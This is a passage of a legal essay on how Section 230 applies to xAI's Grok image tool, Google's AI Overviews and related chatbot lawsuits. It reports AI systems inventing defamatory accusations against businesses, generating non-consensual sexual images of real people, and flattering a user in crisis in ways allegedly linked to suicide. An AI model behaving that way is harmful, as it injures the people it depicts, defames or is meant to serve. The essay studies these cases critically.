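xAI moved St. Clair's suit to federal court and sued her in Texas for filing in the wrong place. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July a New York federal judge refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas while she asked the Second Circuit to intervene.

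xAI has had less success against the January class action, which now has four plaintiffs and is before Judge Pitts, who also has *Forrest*. He let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, as Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reported. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) described the argument over the terms. xAI said that the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not produced screenshots of the sign-up pages. The fourth plaintiff, whose father allegedly altered pictures of her, is not said to use X at all. The court refused to transfer the case, or to pause it during related criminal proceedings, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

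The location could directly affect how Section 230 applies. The January plaintiffs rely partly on California's right of publicity, which protects a person's control over commercial use of their likeness. Courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property includes state law. The Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal intellectual property in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), but the Third Circuit let a state publicity claim against Facebook go ahead in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Neither decision binds a court in Texas.

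No court had been reported as ruling on Section 230 in any of the Grok image cases by early December 2026.

### The case for the user as provider

Section 230 fits these images better than it fits an invented libel. A user chose the victim, supplied her photograph and asked for the sexual alteration, whereas Riehl, the user in *Walters*, did nothing comparable. The same software makes ordinary photo edits, such as brightening a landscape, and cannot detect whether the person pictured consented. If the wrong is sexualising a particular person without her permission, the user chose both the person and the purpose. Judge Seeborg's comparison of prompt and output in *Bouck* also seems to help xAI, because the tool gave the user what he asked for without adding a claim to his message.

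xAI's terms forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons". The company says that it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material, which led to at least 244 arrests. After Virginia and Oregon sued in November, X's safety team said that users had deliberately got round its safeguards. A user who defeats a refusal has done more to cause the image than one who types a simple request.

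In July xAI acted on this position and sued Terry Harwood, a user in South Carolina accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, pointed out that xAI faces other suits in which the plaintiffs argue the opposite. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explained that xAI is using a clause in its terms to try to make Harwood cover the cost of his victims' claims. The clause might entitle xAI to payment from him, but his victims did not agree to it, and it cannot settle who provided the images.

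xAI has received some unintended help from an opponent. Minnesota banned nudification tools from 1 August 2026, and xAI sued to block the law as a restriction on speech. In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state answered that Grok Imagine is a tool and not speech. It cited *Dyroff* and quoted xAI's own description of the output as "images and videos that users create". xAI could repeat both points in a Section 230 case. The analogy with *Dyroff* is poor, however, since the notifications in that case carried messages that other people had written, and Grok Imagine makes the picture.

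### The case for the developer as provider

Users gave Grok a lawful photograph and a request, neither of which was an intimate image. Minnesota's statute defines nudifying as depicting an intimate part that the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that it belongs to the individual. Under that definition, Grok adds the unlawful element when it generates the intimate part.

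A user who asks a chatbot to repeat a libel has already stated the accusation, but a user who asks for a naked picture of a dentist has only described the picture. The bikini images fall somewhere between these cases because they may not show an intimate part, and their wrongfulness may depend on the false impression that the woman posed for them. Even so, Grok made the images realistic enough to give that impression.

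*Accusearch* is the closest precedent, because the company lost protection even though its customers had requested the phone records. xAI could answer that Accusearch solicited an unlawful product, whereas most uses of an image editor are innocent. That difference is real, which is why the "spicy" mode matters. *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026) reported that 35 state attorneys general had described some of Grok's behaviour as "a feature, not a bug", while accepting that other people had also helped create the images.

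People have long used ordinary photo-editing software to make fake nudes, but with that software the user creates the false body himself by selecting, cutting and painting. Grok does nearly all of that work after a one-sentence request, so it should be treated differently. There is no exact point at which assistance becomes creation, but generating the whole body from a short request is clearly creation.

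The developer therefore has the weaker case when its model produces the unlawful part, although the user is also responsible. Under the words "in whole or in part", both can be responsible.

### Whether a missing refusal is a failure to moderate

xAI could describe its missing safeguards as a failure to moderate, which Section 230 normally protects. The Fifth Circuit, whose territory includes Texas, held that the section overrides a Texas law requiring online services to monitor and filter content. Software may do the moderating, as it allegedly did in *Ryan v. X Corp.*, where, as Morrison Foerster (2025) noted, the dispute concerned a suspended account. Goldman, in *Section 230 Ends Lawsuit by Twitter Premium Subscriber*, argues more generally that editorial decisions deserve the same treatment whether people make them or "encode those values into the machines". On that view, deciding which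 requests Grok should refuse is an editorial policy.

The argument works when somebody uploads a finished fake to X and the company fails to remove it, because another person provided that image. (The federal Take It Down Act now requires platforms to remove such images, but that is a separate duty.) When Grok makes the image, xAI has no finished content from anyone else to leave in place.

"Failure to refuse" is also an incomplete description because of how developers train models. A model fresh from pretraining continues text or completes images, but does not reliably follow requests. Developers train it to do what users ask, then train it to decline some requests, and often add filters before and after the model. If a developer omits the refusals, the model has still been trained to follow requests, so when it complies with an abusive one, it is doing something its developer taught it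 to do.

Still, not every missing refusal is a contribution. A model that corrects the spelling of a user's libel adds nothing defamatory, like the site that corrects spelling in the *Roommates.com* opinion, even though a more cautious model might have refused. A missing refusal explains why the output exists without showing who supplied the unlawful part.

Missing safeguards fit more naturally into claims for negligence and defective design. OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors helped it defeat Walters, and the January plaintiffs argue the reverse, that xAI fell below the standard its competitors had set. One claimant, quoted by Techdirt, alleges that her abuser chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. The January plaintiffs go too far when they say that any one of the missing safeguards would have prevented all the images, because filters miss things and determined users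 find ways around them.

Legislators have begun to regulate the tools directly. Fortune (2026) reported that most laws on sexual deepfakes punish the people who make the images, while Texas can hold a site's owner liable if the owner knew that the person depicted had not consented. Minnesota's law applies to the tool regardless of what its owner knew, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access or download. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues because xAI had not shown irreparable harm, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

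A developer could argue that obeying such a law requires monitoring users' requests, which would make the law more like the Texas filtering law. But xAI told the court that it could switch off the relevant editing feature selectively. A duty to withdraw a feature does not require a company to monitor posts, so it is less likely to conflict with Section 230 under the approach in *California v. Meta*.

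## Google's AI Overviews and retrieved pages

Unlike Grok's image editor, which worked from a user's photograph, Google's AI Overviews draw on retrieved web pages that other people wrote. An Overview is a short answer that a language model composes, shown above the ordinary search results with links to related pages. Google can name real outside authors for much of what an Overview states, which OpenAI could not do for the accusation against Mark Walters. Google has difficulty when an Overview makes a claim that none of those authors made.

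In May 2026 a court in Munich held Google responsible for such claims about two publishers. A solar company in Minnesota is suing Google over similar claims, and its case could raise Section 230 directly.

### How an Overview can confuse two companies

Search software ranks pages by how well they match the query and passes the most promising text to the model. The model then writes its own answer, which can repeat a page, reword it or depart from it.

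Both steps can go wrong in the same search. Suppose someone searches for a company's name and the word "scam", but nobody has written about a scam by that company. The best match may be a page about a scam by a company with a similar name. A good model would distinguish the two companies or answer that it had found nothing, but a worse one attributes the scam to the company in the query. Links do not prevent this, because a page can be relevant to a paragraph without supporting every claim in it.

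### The Munich injunction

The two claimants in Munich were a publishing house that sells books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes on technology and history. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) describes what Google displayed on 20 January 2026 after a search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested.

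The Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. It also linked the publishers to two other companies they had no connection with. Six days later, a new search produced a different text, according to which the shop billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many could not remember. Both Overviews cited a law firm's warning that did not concern either publisher.

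The publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information. By the time of the ruling, the Overviews for the same search included a warning not to confuse the shop with the other business. Google argued that this made an order unnecessary. The court disagreed, because Google could not rule out that its software would generate the false claims again.

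On 28 May the court issued a preliminary injunction against most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law does not require fault for such an order, and the case did not involve damages.

Google had relied on a rule that Germany's Federal Court of Justice laid down for search engines in 2018. A search engine does not have to check the pages it lists, and must act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation of the law. The Munich judges declined to extend this rule to Overviews. They reasoned that ordinary results lead to pages whose authors Google does not know and whose facts it cannot easily verify, while an Overview evaluates those pages in its own words and under its own headings, and Google can check the result against the pages. They added that people need search engines to find their way around the internet but can manage without Overviews.

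The court gave most weight to the claims that were missing from the linked pages. None of those pages contained a connection between the publishers and the other companies, or an accusation that the publishers frequently changed their names, so the court treated these claims as Google's own statements. It also pointed out that the publishers could not sue whoever wrote the linked pages over an accusation the pages did not contain. So if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a less obvious one. Volokh makes much the same objection to Section 230 immunity for chatbots.

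Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared an Overview to a headline, which many people read without the article, and held that the chance to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it. It added that a summary people always had to check would not be very useful. *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (Mealey's, 2025) describes an Illinois case in which a man alleges that an Overview said he had a drug conviction and a life sentence for several murders. Google used a similar defence there, arguing that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking the answer as fact, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). This argument is harder to make about ordinary users than about Riehl, who had a copy of the real complaint.

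The Munich ruling covers invented connections and also claims in the Overview that may have come from online reviews, such as that the shop ignored written enquiries. Google submitted reviews in which customers complained about subscriptions they had paid for and not received. The court prohibited the claims anyway, because Google had put them into its own words and had not shown that they were true. Section 230 would probably lead to a different result for a claim that a reviewer had already made. But if an Overview turns a few complaints into the statement that a company "is known for" bad practices, the generalisation may be new.

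The publishers lost on two points. They had not shown that a claim about working with a debt collector was false. The court also refused to prohibit the claim that they sold subscriptions by dubious means, because it found that claim in neither Overview. But the first Overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words.

Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google said it would appeal. No decision on an appeal had emerged by early December 2026.

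Four days after the Munich ruling, another German court took a much more favourable view of Overviews. In LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), a perfume company objected that Overviews and Google's AI Mode named its trademarks when they listed cheaper imitations. The judges dismissed the case. They regarded the AI answers as a new format for search results and held that Google did not steer their content.

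The two outcomes are compatible. The Berlin claim depended on whether Google had used the trademarks in its own commercial communication, and the answers summarised pages that did compare the perfumes. The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Berlin judges wrote that an answer depends solely on which published information fits the query, although they mentioned in their account of the facts that the model also follows instructions for summarising pages. Training also affects the answer. The Munich court's description is closer to how a language model works.

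### *Wolf River Electric v. Google*

In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, found an Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. According to the complaint in Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), he had never sued it.

The Overview cited four pages: a Minnesota Star Tribune article about hidden fees in solar sales, a customer's review, the attorney general's announcement of a 2022 lawsuit against other solar businesses, and a local news report on that lawsuit. The complaint states that neither the announcement nor the news report mentions Wolf River. It makes the narrower claim that the Star Tribune article never reports such a lawsuit. One possible explanation is that the article mentioned Wolf River and the model combined it with the pages about the lawsuit, but the complaint does not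 establish this.

Other searches produced inconsistent versions of the story. One Overview dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. The second also listed Wolf River among "solar lending companies", although Wolf River does not lend money. A third Overview mentioned settlements that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers, and Wolf River says this implied that it was guilty.

Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "lawsuit" to the company's name. Google could argue that the idea of a lawsuit came from users, since the complaint quotes its explanation that these suggestions reflect real searches. But someone who searches for a lawsuit has not asserted that there is one. The user's contribution is closer to Riehl's request for a summary than to a request for a false story.

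Wolf River has much better evidence of harm than Walters had. The company says a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 because of what Google had displayed. It put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's case as considerably stronger than some earlier AI libel suits, partly because the company does not appear to be a public figure. If it isn't, it should not have to prove actual malice to establish liability.

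Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. By early December, no reports had appeared of a later ruling or of Google raising Section 230 in the case, so how the statute would apply is a matter of argument.

### Search snippets and map pins

Google's best precedents are two appeals about search engines. In one, *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), O'Kroley sued over a Google snippet, the short extract below a search result, that showed two entries from a list of Texas court cases with only an ellipsis between them. The Sixth Circuit held that removing spaces, changing the font and leaving the result online after a complaint are things publishers ordinarily do, and that Google had not materially contributed to the unlawful content.

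*Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019) concerned a more substantial transformation. Fourteen locksmith companies complained that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were filling their search results with scammers who pretended to have local shops. The search engines turned the scammers' false addresses into pins on a map. When a scammer indicated only a general area, the software chose a spot within it. The D.C. Circuit held that Section 230 protected the search engines because they had converted location information from third parties into pictures using a neutral algorithm, one that treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike.

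*Marshall's Locksmith* strongly supports Google when an Overview accurately rewords someone else's falsehood. The scammers lied about having a shop nearby, and the map pin expressed the same lie in another form. The software supplied a missing location, but only within the area the scammer had indicated. The comparison therefore fails if Google argues that software may also supply a missing connection between two facts. If the complaint is right, no page cited to Wolf River's potential customers indicated that the attorney general was suing the company.

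*O'Kroley* is closer to both Overview cases, because neither entry on the Texas list was false and the damaging impression came from how Google's software combined them. A court that read the decision broadly could protect an Overview that combined two pages by mistake. But the ellipsis in a snippet shows that text has been left out, while the Overview about Wolf River stated in a complete sentence that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit". *O'Kroley* protects the shortening of a page, and extending it to new sentences would protect a different activity. Business Law Today's *Beyond the Search Bar* (2024) makes a similar distinction between search engines, which typically link to websites, and chatbots, which synthesise information from them.

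### From quotation to synthesis

In their article on harmful AI speech, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley distinguish systems that extract existing text from those that generate new text. Several degrees of paraphrase lie between a direct quotation and a synthesis of many sources. The further an answer moves from its sources, the harder it becomes for the developer to attribute the answer to the sources' authors.

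A search result can repeat a source's words faithfully and still change their meaning. A Google search about what to do after a seizure once returned advice to hold the person down and put something in their mouth. A University of Utah health page had listed these as things *not* to do. Google's software quoted the items accurately but omitted the warning, so the result gave dangerous advice that no outside author had given.

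Under the material-contribution test, this looks like the edit in *Roommates.com* that deletes "not" from a message. Google could reply that *O'Kroley* protected another misleading extract that software produced automatically. That reply has some force, but the reader in *O'Kroley* could see that the text was broken up, whereas the seizure advice looked complete. A court should therefore compare the answer's meaning with the page's meaning, and use the wording only as a rough guide.

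The table shows four versions of one false claim, that an imaginary company called Alder Roofing keeps deposits for work it never does. The last column is legal argument, since no American court has ruled on these variations in an AI answer.

| Version | What the pages contain | What the Overview states | Position under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | A blogger falsely writes, "Alder Roofing kept my deposit and never came back" | The blogger's sentence, in quotation marks | Strong defence: the blogger supplied the falsehood |
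| Paraphrased accurately | The same blog post | "One customer says Alder Roofing kept a deposit without doing the work" | Strong defence, supported by *Marshall's Locksmith* |
| Merged | One page truthfully reports that Alder Roofing repaired a school; another truthfully reports that Elder Roofing kept deposits | "Alder Roofing, which repaired a school, kept customers' deposits" | Weak defence: both authors told the truth, and *O'Kroley* is Google's best argument |
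| Unsupported | The pages give only Alder Roofing's address and opening hours | "Alder Roofing kept customers' deposits" | Very weak defence: no page supplied any part of the accusation |

Small changes can move an answer from one row towards another. If the paraphrase leaves out "one customer says", it presents an allegation as fact, though the blogger did too. If "one customer" becomes "many customers", the model has added the exaggeration. The blogger would still be a provider of the original accusation, and Google could be responsible for making it worse.

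The merged version contains more outside material than the unsupported one, but the accusation against Alder Roofing is just as new. The difference may matter more for negligence, because a merging error is easier to explain than an accusation with no source, and probably easier to prevent. A developer can test whether its software confuses similar names, and a claimant can show the court the two pages and the sentence that combined them.

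### How often answers misstate their sources

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest study of AI answers about news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, including serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

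These figures do not measure how often the assistants invented accusations. A missing link counted as a sourcing problem, even though the facts may have been correct. The journalists also knew which assistant they were assessing, and the companies have since replaced the models. An earlier BBC study found that 13% of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles had altered wording or did not appear in the article. Quotation marks in an answer are therefore weak evidence that somebody else wrote the words.

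In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. A developer that relies on Section 230 would need more accurate records of its sources, because a citation to the wrong publisher does not show that another person provided the claim.

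Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford compared medical answers with their cited sources, statement by statement, in a study published in April 2025. When GPT-4o could search the web, the sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The errors must have been concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement had independently had a 70% chance of support, only 17% of answers with five statements would have been fully supported:

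0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported on a study that found AI Overviews regularly gave incorrect information and included facts that their cited sources did not support. An unsupported fact can still be true, since the model may have learned it in training. A libel claim requires a false statement, so the rate of unsupported statements overstates the rate of possible libels.

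### Choosing sources and staying faithful to them

These studies mostly measure a whole product, so they cannot show whether the search or the model caused an error. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test, released in December 2024, tests the model separately. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a question or request, and other models judge whether the document supports its answer. Because the researchers choose the document, bad search results cannot explain a failure. The best model at launch scored 83.6% on the test's 1,719 examples, so even with the right document, it sometimes departed from the text.

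Choosing sources raises much the same issues as choosing pretraining data, and the developer's defence is similarly strong unless the developer seeks out a source because of its unlawful content. If a newspaper falsely accuses Alder Roofing and an Overview repeats the accusation accurately, the newspaper supplied the falsehood, even though Google's software chose the newspaper.

Faithfulness to retrieved pages depends largely on preference tuning and the system prompt. In 2022 Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to support its answers with exact quotations from retrieved pages. Raters compared its answers, and training rewarded those that were plausible and well supported. Raters judged that 80% of answers met both criteria on one set of factual questions, and 67% on a harder set that called for explanations. When the model declined to answer the third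 of questions it was least certain about, these figures rose to 90% and 80% for the rest.

The researchers also found that an answer can be supported by its source and still be false. A model that follows its sources closely will also follow unreliable ones. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

For a developer, this changes which errors remain. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers about companies, 20 repeat a false accusation from a page and 30 contain one that the model added. If training reduces the second group to 5, the total falls from 50 to 25, while the share with an outside author rises from 40% to 80%:

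20/50 = 40%  20/25 = 80%

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how training for faithfulness can both reduce harm and strengthen the developer's Section 230 defence. Rewarding confident answers could increase harm and weaken that defence. An Overview that opens with "Yes" when no page supports the accusation may please users who want a clear reply, but Google can't attribute the "Yes" to any page's author.

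A developer can also check each claim against the retrieved pages before displaying the answer, much as the Munich court thought Google could. An American claimant might cite the lack of such a check as evidence of negligence. If the developer kept the results, it would have a record of which page supported which claim, which it would need to prove that somebody else had made the accusation.

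## What the cases share and where they differ

Proof that someone else wrote the words helps a developer only if that person also supplied what made the output unlawful. Such proof would help Google with an AI Overview, but it did not help OpenAI in *GEMA*, where everyone agreed that songwriters had written the lyrics. The table compares the seven cases on this and related points. In the last column, "Decided" marks a court's ruling and "Argument" marks a prediction.

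| Case | Design choice | What was unlawful, or allegedly so | Who supplied it | How specific the choice was | What the company knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Roommates.com* | Compulsory menus about sex, sexual orientation and children | Stating a preference in housing | The site wrote the options; subscribers chose | Specific | What its own form asked | Decided: no Section 230 protection for the menus. A later ruling found the preferences lawful |
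| Meta's advertising tools (*Bouck*) | A generative tool that rewrites advertisements | False promises about investments | Scammers and, allegedly, Meta's tool | General | Disputed | Decided on the pleadings: no protection. The case later failed under securities law |
| Song lyrics (*GEMA*) | Training on web data that included the songs | Copying without permission | OpenAI, according to the court | General | That models memorise some text | Decided under German copyright law: OpenAI liable, appeal pending. Argument: Section 230 would probably cover a memorised libel |
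| False accusations (*Walters*, *Starbuck*) | Training that leaves a model inclined to guess | Invented crimes | No known outside author | General, unless Starbuck proves his theory of deliberate bias | OpenAI: that models make errors. Google: also Starbuck's complaints | Decided on defamation law: OpenAI won; Starbuck's case continues. Argument: probably no protection |
| GPT-4o's flattery (*Raine*) | Reward signals and an instruction to stay in the conversation | Alleged encouragement of suicide | Mostly the model; the user raised the subject | General for the signals, more specific for the instruction | That flattery was a risk | Argument: a claim about design is likelier to avoid Section 230 than one about words |
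| Grok's images | Permissive prompt, "spicy" mode, weak refusals | Sexual images of real people without consent | The user chose the person; Grok made the body | Mixed | Reports of the problem from August 2025 | Argument: probably no protection where Grok generated the intimate part |
| AI Overviews | Retrieval, followed by a newly written summary | False claims about businesses | No outside author, where the pages lack the claim | General | In Munich, what the publishers' complaint described | Decided under German law: Google responsible. Argument: protection for accurate paraphrase, probably none for invention |

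Only two of these rows contain a ruling on Section 230, and the *Bouck* ruling came before either side had presented evidence. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), a law firm's summary of its lawyers' work, describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the section at that stage when a claimant alleges that AI tools contributed to unlawful content. Its examples, *Forrest* and *Bouck*, are both trial-court rulings from the same district, so the trend could easily reverse on appeal.

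The results depend much more on who supplied the unlawful element than on how specific the design choice was. Meta lost the defence even though its writing tool served honest advertisers as well as scammers. A company's knowledge has mattered mainly after the defence failed, when the claimant had to prove fault.

### Generated text as the developer's own

The simplest reading of Section 230 treats anything a model writes as its developer's content. Justice Neil Gorsuch described a version of this reading at the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), in which relatives of a student killed by ISIS gunmen sued over YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos. Section 230 covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Gorsuch reasoned that a company is protected if its software does only those things, and becomes a content provider only if it does something more.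 He said that artificial intelligence "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", and that this goes beyond those functions.

In this remark, Gorsuch was restating what he took to be the claimants' argument, though people often cite it as his own opinion. He went on, "let's assume that's right", and the claimants' lawyer answered that it wasn't quite their theory. The Court then disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230.

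Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, were more definite. They said the law does not protect anyone who creates or develops content "even in part", and that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". Their reading gives "creation" its ordinary meaning. A judge could apply it without seeing any training records, and an injured person would always have someone to sue.

The two versions differ over accurate summaries. Gorsuch's could protect them because summarising a document is a way of digesting it, while Wyden and Cox's apparently would not. At the same hearing, Justice Brett Kavanaugh said that if organising content makes a website a covered service, it would be odd for the website to lose its protection for doing so, because courts don't usually read a statute to "defeat itself". A developer could make the same argument about digesting content to defend summaries.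 That argument would not have helped OpenAI in *Walters*, because ChatGPT had never read the complaint it was supposed to summarise.

The phrase "in part" is also hard to limit if any contribution counts. The claimants in *Gonzalez* argued that a YouTube thumbnail was a joint creation because YouTube had added a web address to a picture from someone else's video. Justice Samuel Alito replied that a service wanting protection would then have to stop using thumbnails. Wyden and Cox's reading has a similar problem when a chatbot only corrects the spelling in a user's libel.

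### The user as the source

Louis Shaheen, a practising lawyer, reads the same text as protecting AI companies. According to The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, he reasons that their products are interactive computer services and that the outputs stem from what users type. Courts have also consistently presumed that cases should be "resolved in favor of immunity". But Shaheen calls the protection overbroad and harmful, and would make companies take preventive measures before they could claim it. The same review describes an article by Veronica Arias that reaches a similar conclusion from the training data. She argues that developers train the models but all the content comes from third parties, so an AI platform cannot be the speaker.

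This reading fully accepts what courts have said for years, that software may process other people's material and that doubtful cases should be decided in the service's favor. But that presumption applies when it is unclear who provided something, so it cannot make a user who asked an innocent question the author of an accusation.

The prompt is a much better candidate for the material contribution when the user wants something harmful. R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, a think tank's argument against a bill that would remove those protections, gives the hypothetical example of a user who types "Create a harmful lie about Tony Danza" and gets one, though ChatGPT refused when asked. The user chose the victim and asked for a statement that was false and harmful. But if the reply accuses Danza of theft, that specific accusation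 came from the model.

A prompt can therefore be one of several sources of an output. Goldman suggested, in a paper quoted by Reason, that the law might treat the model and its users as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. Section 230 hardly needs a new status for this, since its definition already allows several people to be responsible "in part". The lack of precedent matters more later, when a court has to divide damages between a company and a user nobody can find.

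### Deciding output by output

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which usually defends Section 230, took a position between these two in February 2026. In *Generative AI and Section 230*, EFF argues that a company keeps its protection if its AI "simply aggregates existing information, as a search engine does", even if the information is defamatory, but loses it if the AI fabricates harmful content. Many outputs combine contributions from the user and the model. EFF would leave those to the courts, because Congress would find it very hard to write a good rule before judges had worked through some real cases.

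Under this approach, the same chatbot can be protected for a sentence it took from a newspaper and exposed to liability for the next, which it made up. The approach needs no special rule for AI, and its results match those the material-contribution test would probably give. EFF's acceptance that the section doesn't cover invented content also carries some weight, because EFF has often argued for broad protection.

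A rule that depends on where a sentence came from creates uncertainty and will rarely end a lawsuit early, because a company can seldom prove the source before discovery. EFF itself objects to long lawsuits (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*).

"Aggregates" is also ambiguous. When an Overview merges true reports about two different roofers into a false accusation, it both aggregates existing information and fabricates a claim. EFF's paper puts such blends in its grey area. A clearer test is whether either page contained the accusation.

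### Suing over the product

Claims of defective design or negligence, like those in *Garcia*, avoid the argument over authorship. They concern decisions engineers make, such as which reward signal to use and whether to test long conversations. In *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, Graham Ryan (2024) expected litigation over generative AI to depend partly on whether such claims treat the developer as a publisher.

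Support for this approach is growing in cases about social media. According to Crowell & Moring, a New Mexico trial court held on 6 August 2026 that Section 230 does not protect the design of Meta's products, including its algorithms and features meant to keep people engaged. The court in *M.P. v. Meta* reached the opposite conclusion about algorithms, so a claimant's chances may depend heavily on the court.

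Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on the *Garcia* case, told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI's decision not to raise Section 230 was "kind of a recognition" by some companies that the defence probably fails for chatbots. That reads too much into one company's tactics. OpenAI did raise the defence in *Raine*, and a defendant may leave out an argument simply because it prefers others.

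Product claims suit *Raine* far better than *Walters*. In *Raine*, the harm is physical, and a developer can measure and reduce a model's tendency to agree with people in a crisis. A libel, as alleged in *Walters*, harms someone through what a sentence means, so a plaintiff who calls the sentence a product defect still has to deal with defamation law, including its rules on fault.

A developer that falls outside Section 230's categories may also turn to the First Amendment, arguing that output that isn't a third party's speech must be its own. Crowell & Moring warns that features that generate new material could lose both kinds of protection. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to suspend a California law on addictive feeds, reasoning that the feeds reflected users' speech rather than the platforms'. His reasoning only weakly supports the firm's warning, because a feed that reflects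 what users like is quite different from a paragraph no user wrote. The ruling is on appeal.

### Making the words or making them unlawful

Suppose a blogger falsely accuses a builder of fraud, and a chatbot accurately rewords the accusation. Wyden and Cox would presumably deny protection because the chatbot made the new sentence. EFF would probably support protection because the accusation already existed. They disagree about whether responsibility for "creation or development" means producing the words or contributing what makes them unlawful.

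The textual argument is stronger than it first appears, because the *Roommates.com* majority was defining "development" when it tied responsibility to unlawfulness. The statute lists "creation" separately, and a model that writes a sentence has created it in the everyday sense. Seeborg used the same word when he called the generated advertisements "the creation of Meta".

But courts have not treated writing the words as necessary or sufficient for losing protection. Accusearch lost its protection even though, as Ryan notes, it did not modify the phone records. The search engines in *Marshall's Locksmith* kept theirs even though they turned addresses into map pins. Both results make sense if "information" means what a statement conveys. A rule based on wording would also give developers a reason to copy sources word for word, despite the copyright risk.

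The better test is who made the output unlawful, but a developer whose model invents an accusation fares no better under it. If nobody had made the accusation before, whoever produced the words also made them unlawful.

### General choices and particular outputs

A developer's decisions about data and tuning affect every reply, so a developer can argue that it contributed equally to all of them and therefore didn't contribute materially to any. The best authority for this argument is *Force v. Facebook* (2019), in which the plaintiffs alleged that Facebook's algorithms had helped promote content from Hamas. The Second Circuit protected the algorithms, reasoning that they matched posts to users by "objective factors applicable to any content", whether the subject was soccer, Picasso or plumbers.

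The same court also emphasised that posts reached users "materially unaltered". A reward signal applied to both recipes and medical advice is general in the way *Force* describes, but it trains a model to write something new, so the developer can rely only on the court's reasoning about generality.

*Vargas v. Facebook* (2023) limits the argument further. Facebook sorted users into categories and gave advertisers menus and buttons to exclude some categories. The claimants said this hid housing advertisements from women of colour, single parents and others. In an unpublished ruling, the Ninth Circuit held that a patently discriminatory tool offered to housing advertisers does not become "neutral" because other advertisers can use it too. The court stressed that Facebook had offered the tool "specifically and knowingly" to housing advertisers. The same reasoning might apply to xAI's "spicy"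 mode, which had lawful uses but also produced nudity of real people.

Malcolm Stewart, who argued for the US government in *Gonzalez*, told the justices that neutrality mattered to whether YouTube had aided terrorists but had no role under Section 230, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. In his example, a job site that steered better-paid work towards white applicants could be sued for using that criterion but would still be protected for what employers wrote in the advertisements. On this approach, a family could challenge a training reward for agreement without proving that OpenAI provided every agreeable reply.

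How specific a training choice must be to count as a material contribution depends on whether someone else supplied the unlawful part. If a blogger wrote the libel, only a choice aimed at the libel should make the developer responsible as well. If nobody else wrote it, the developer has no other provider to name, however general its training was. The general nature of the training may still show that the developer took reasonable care.

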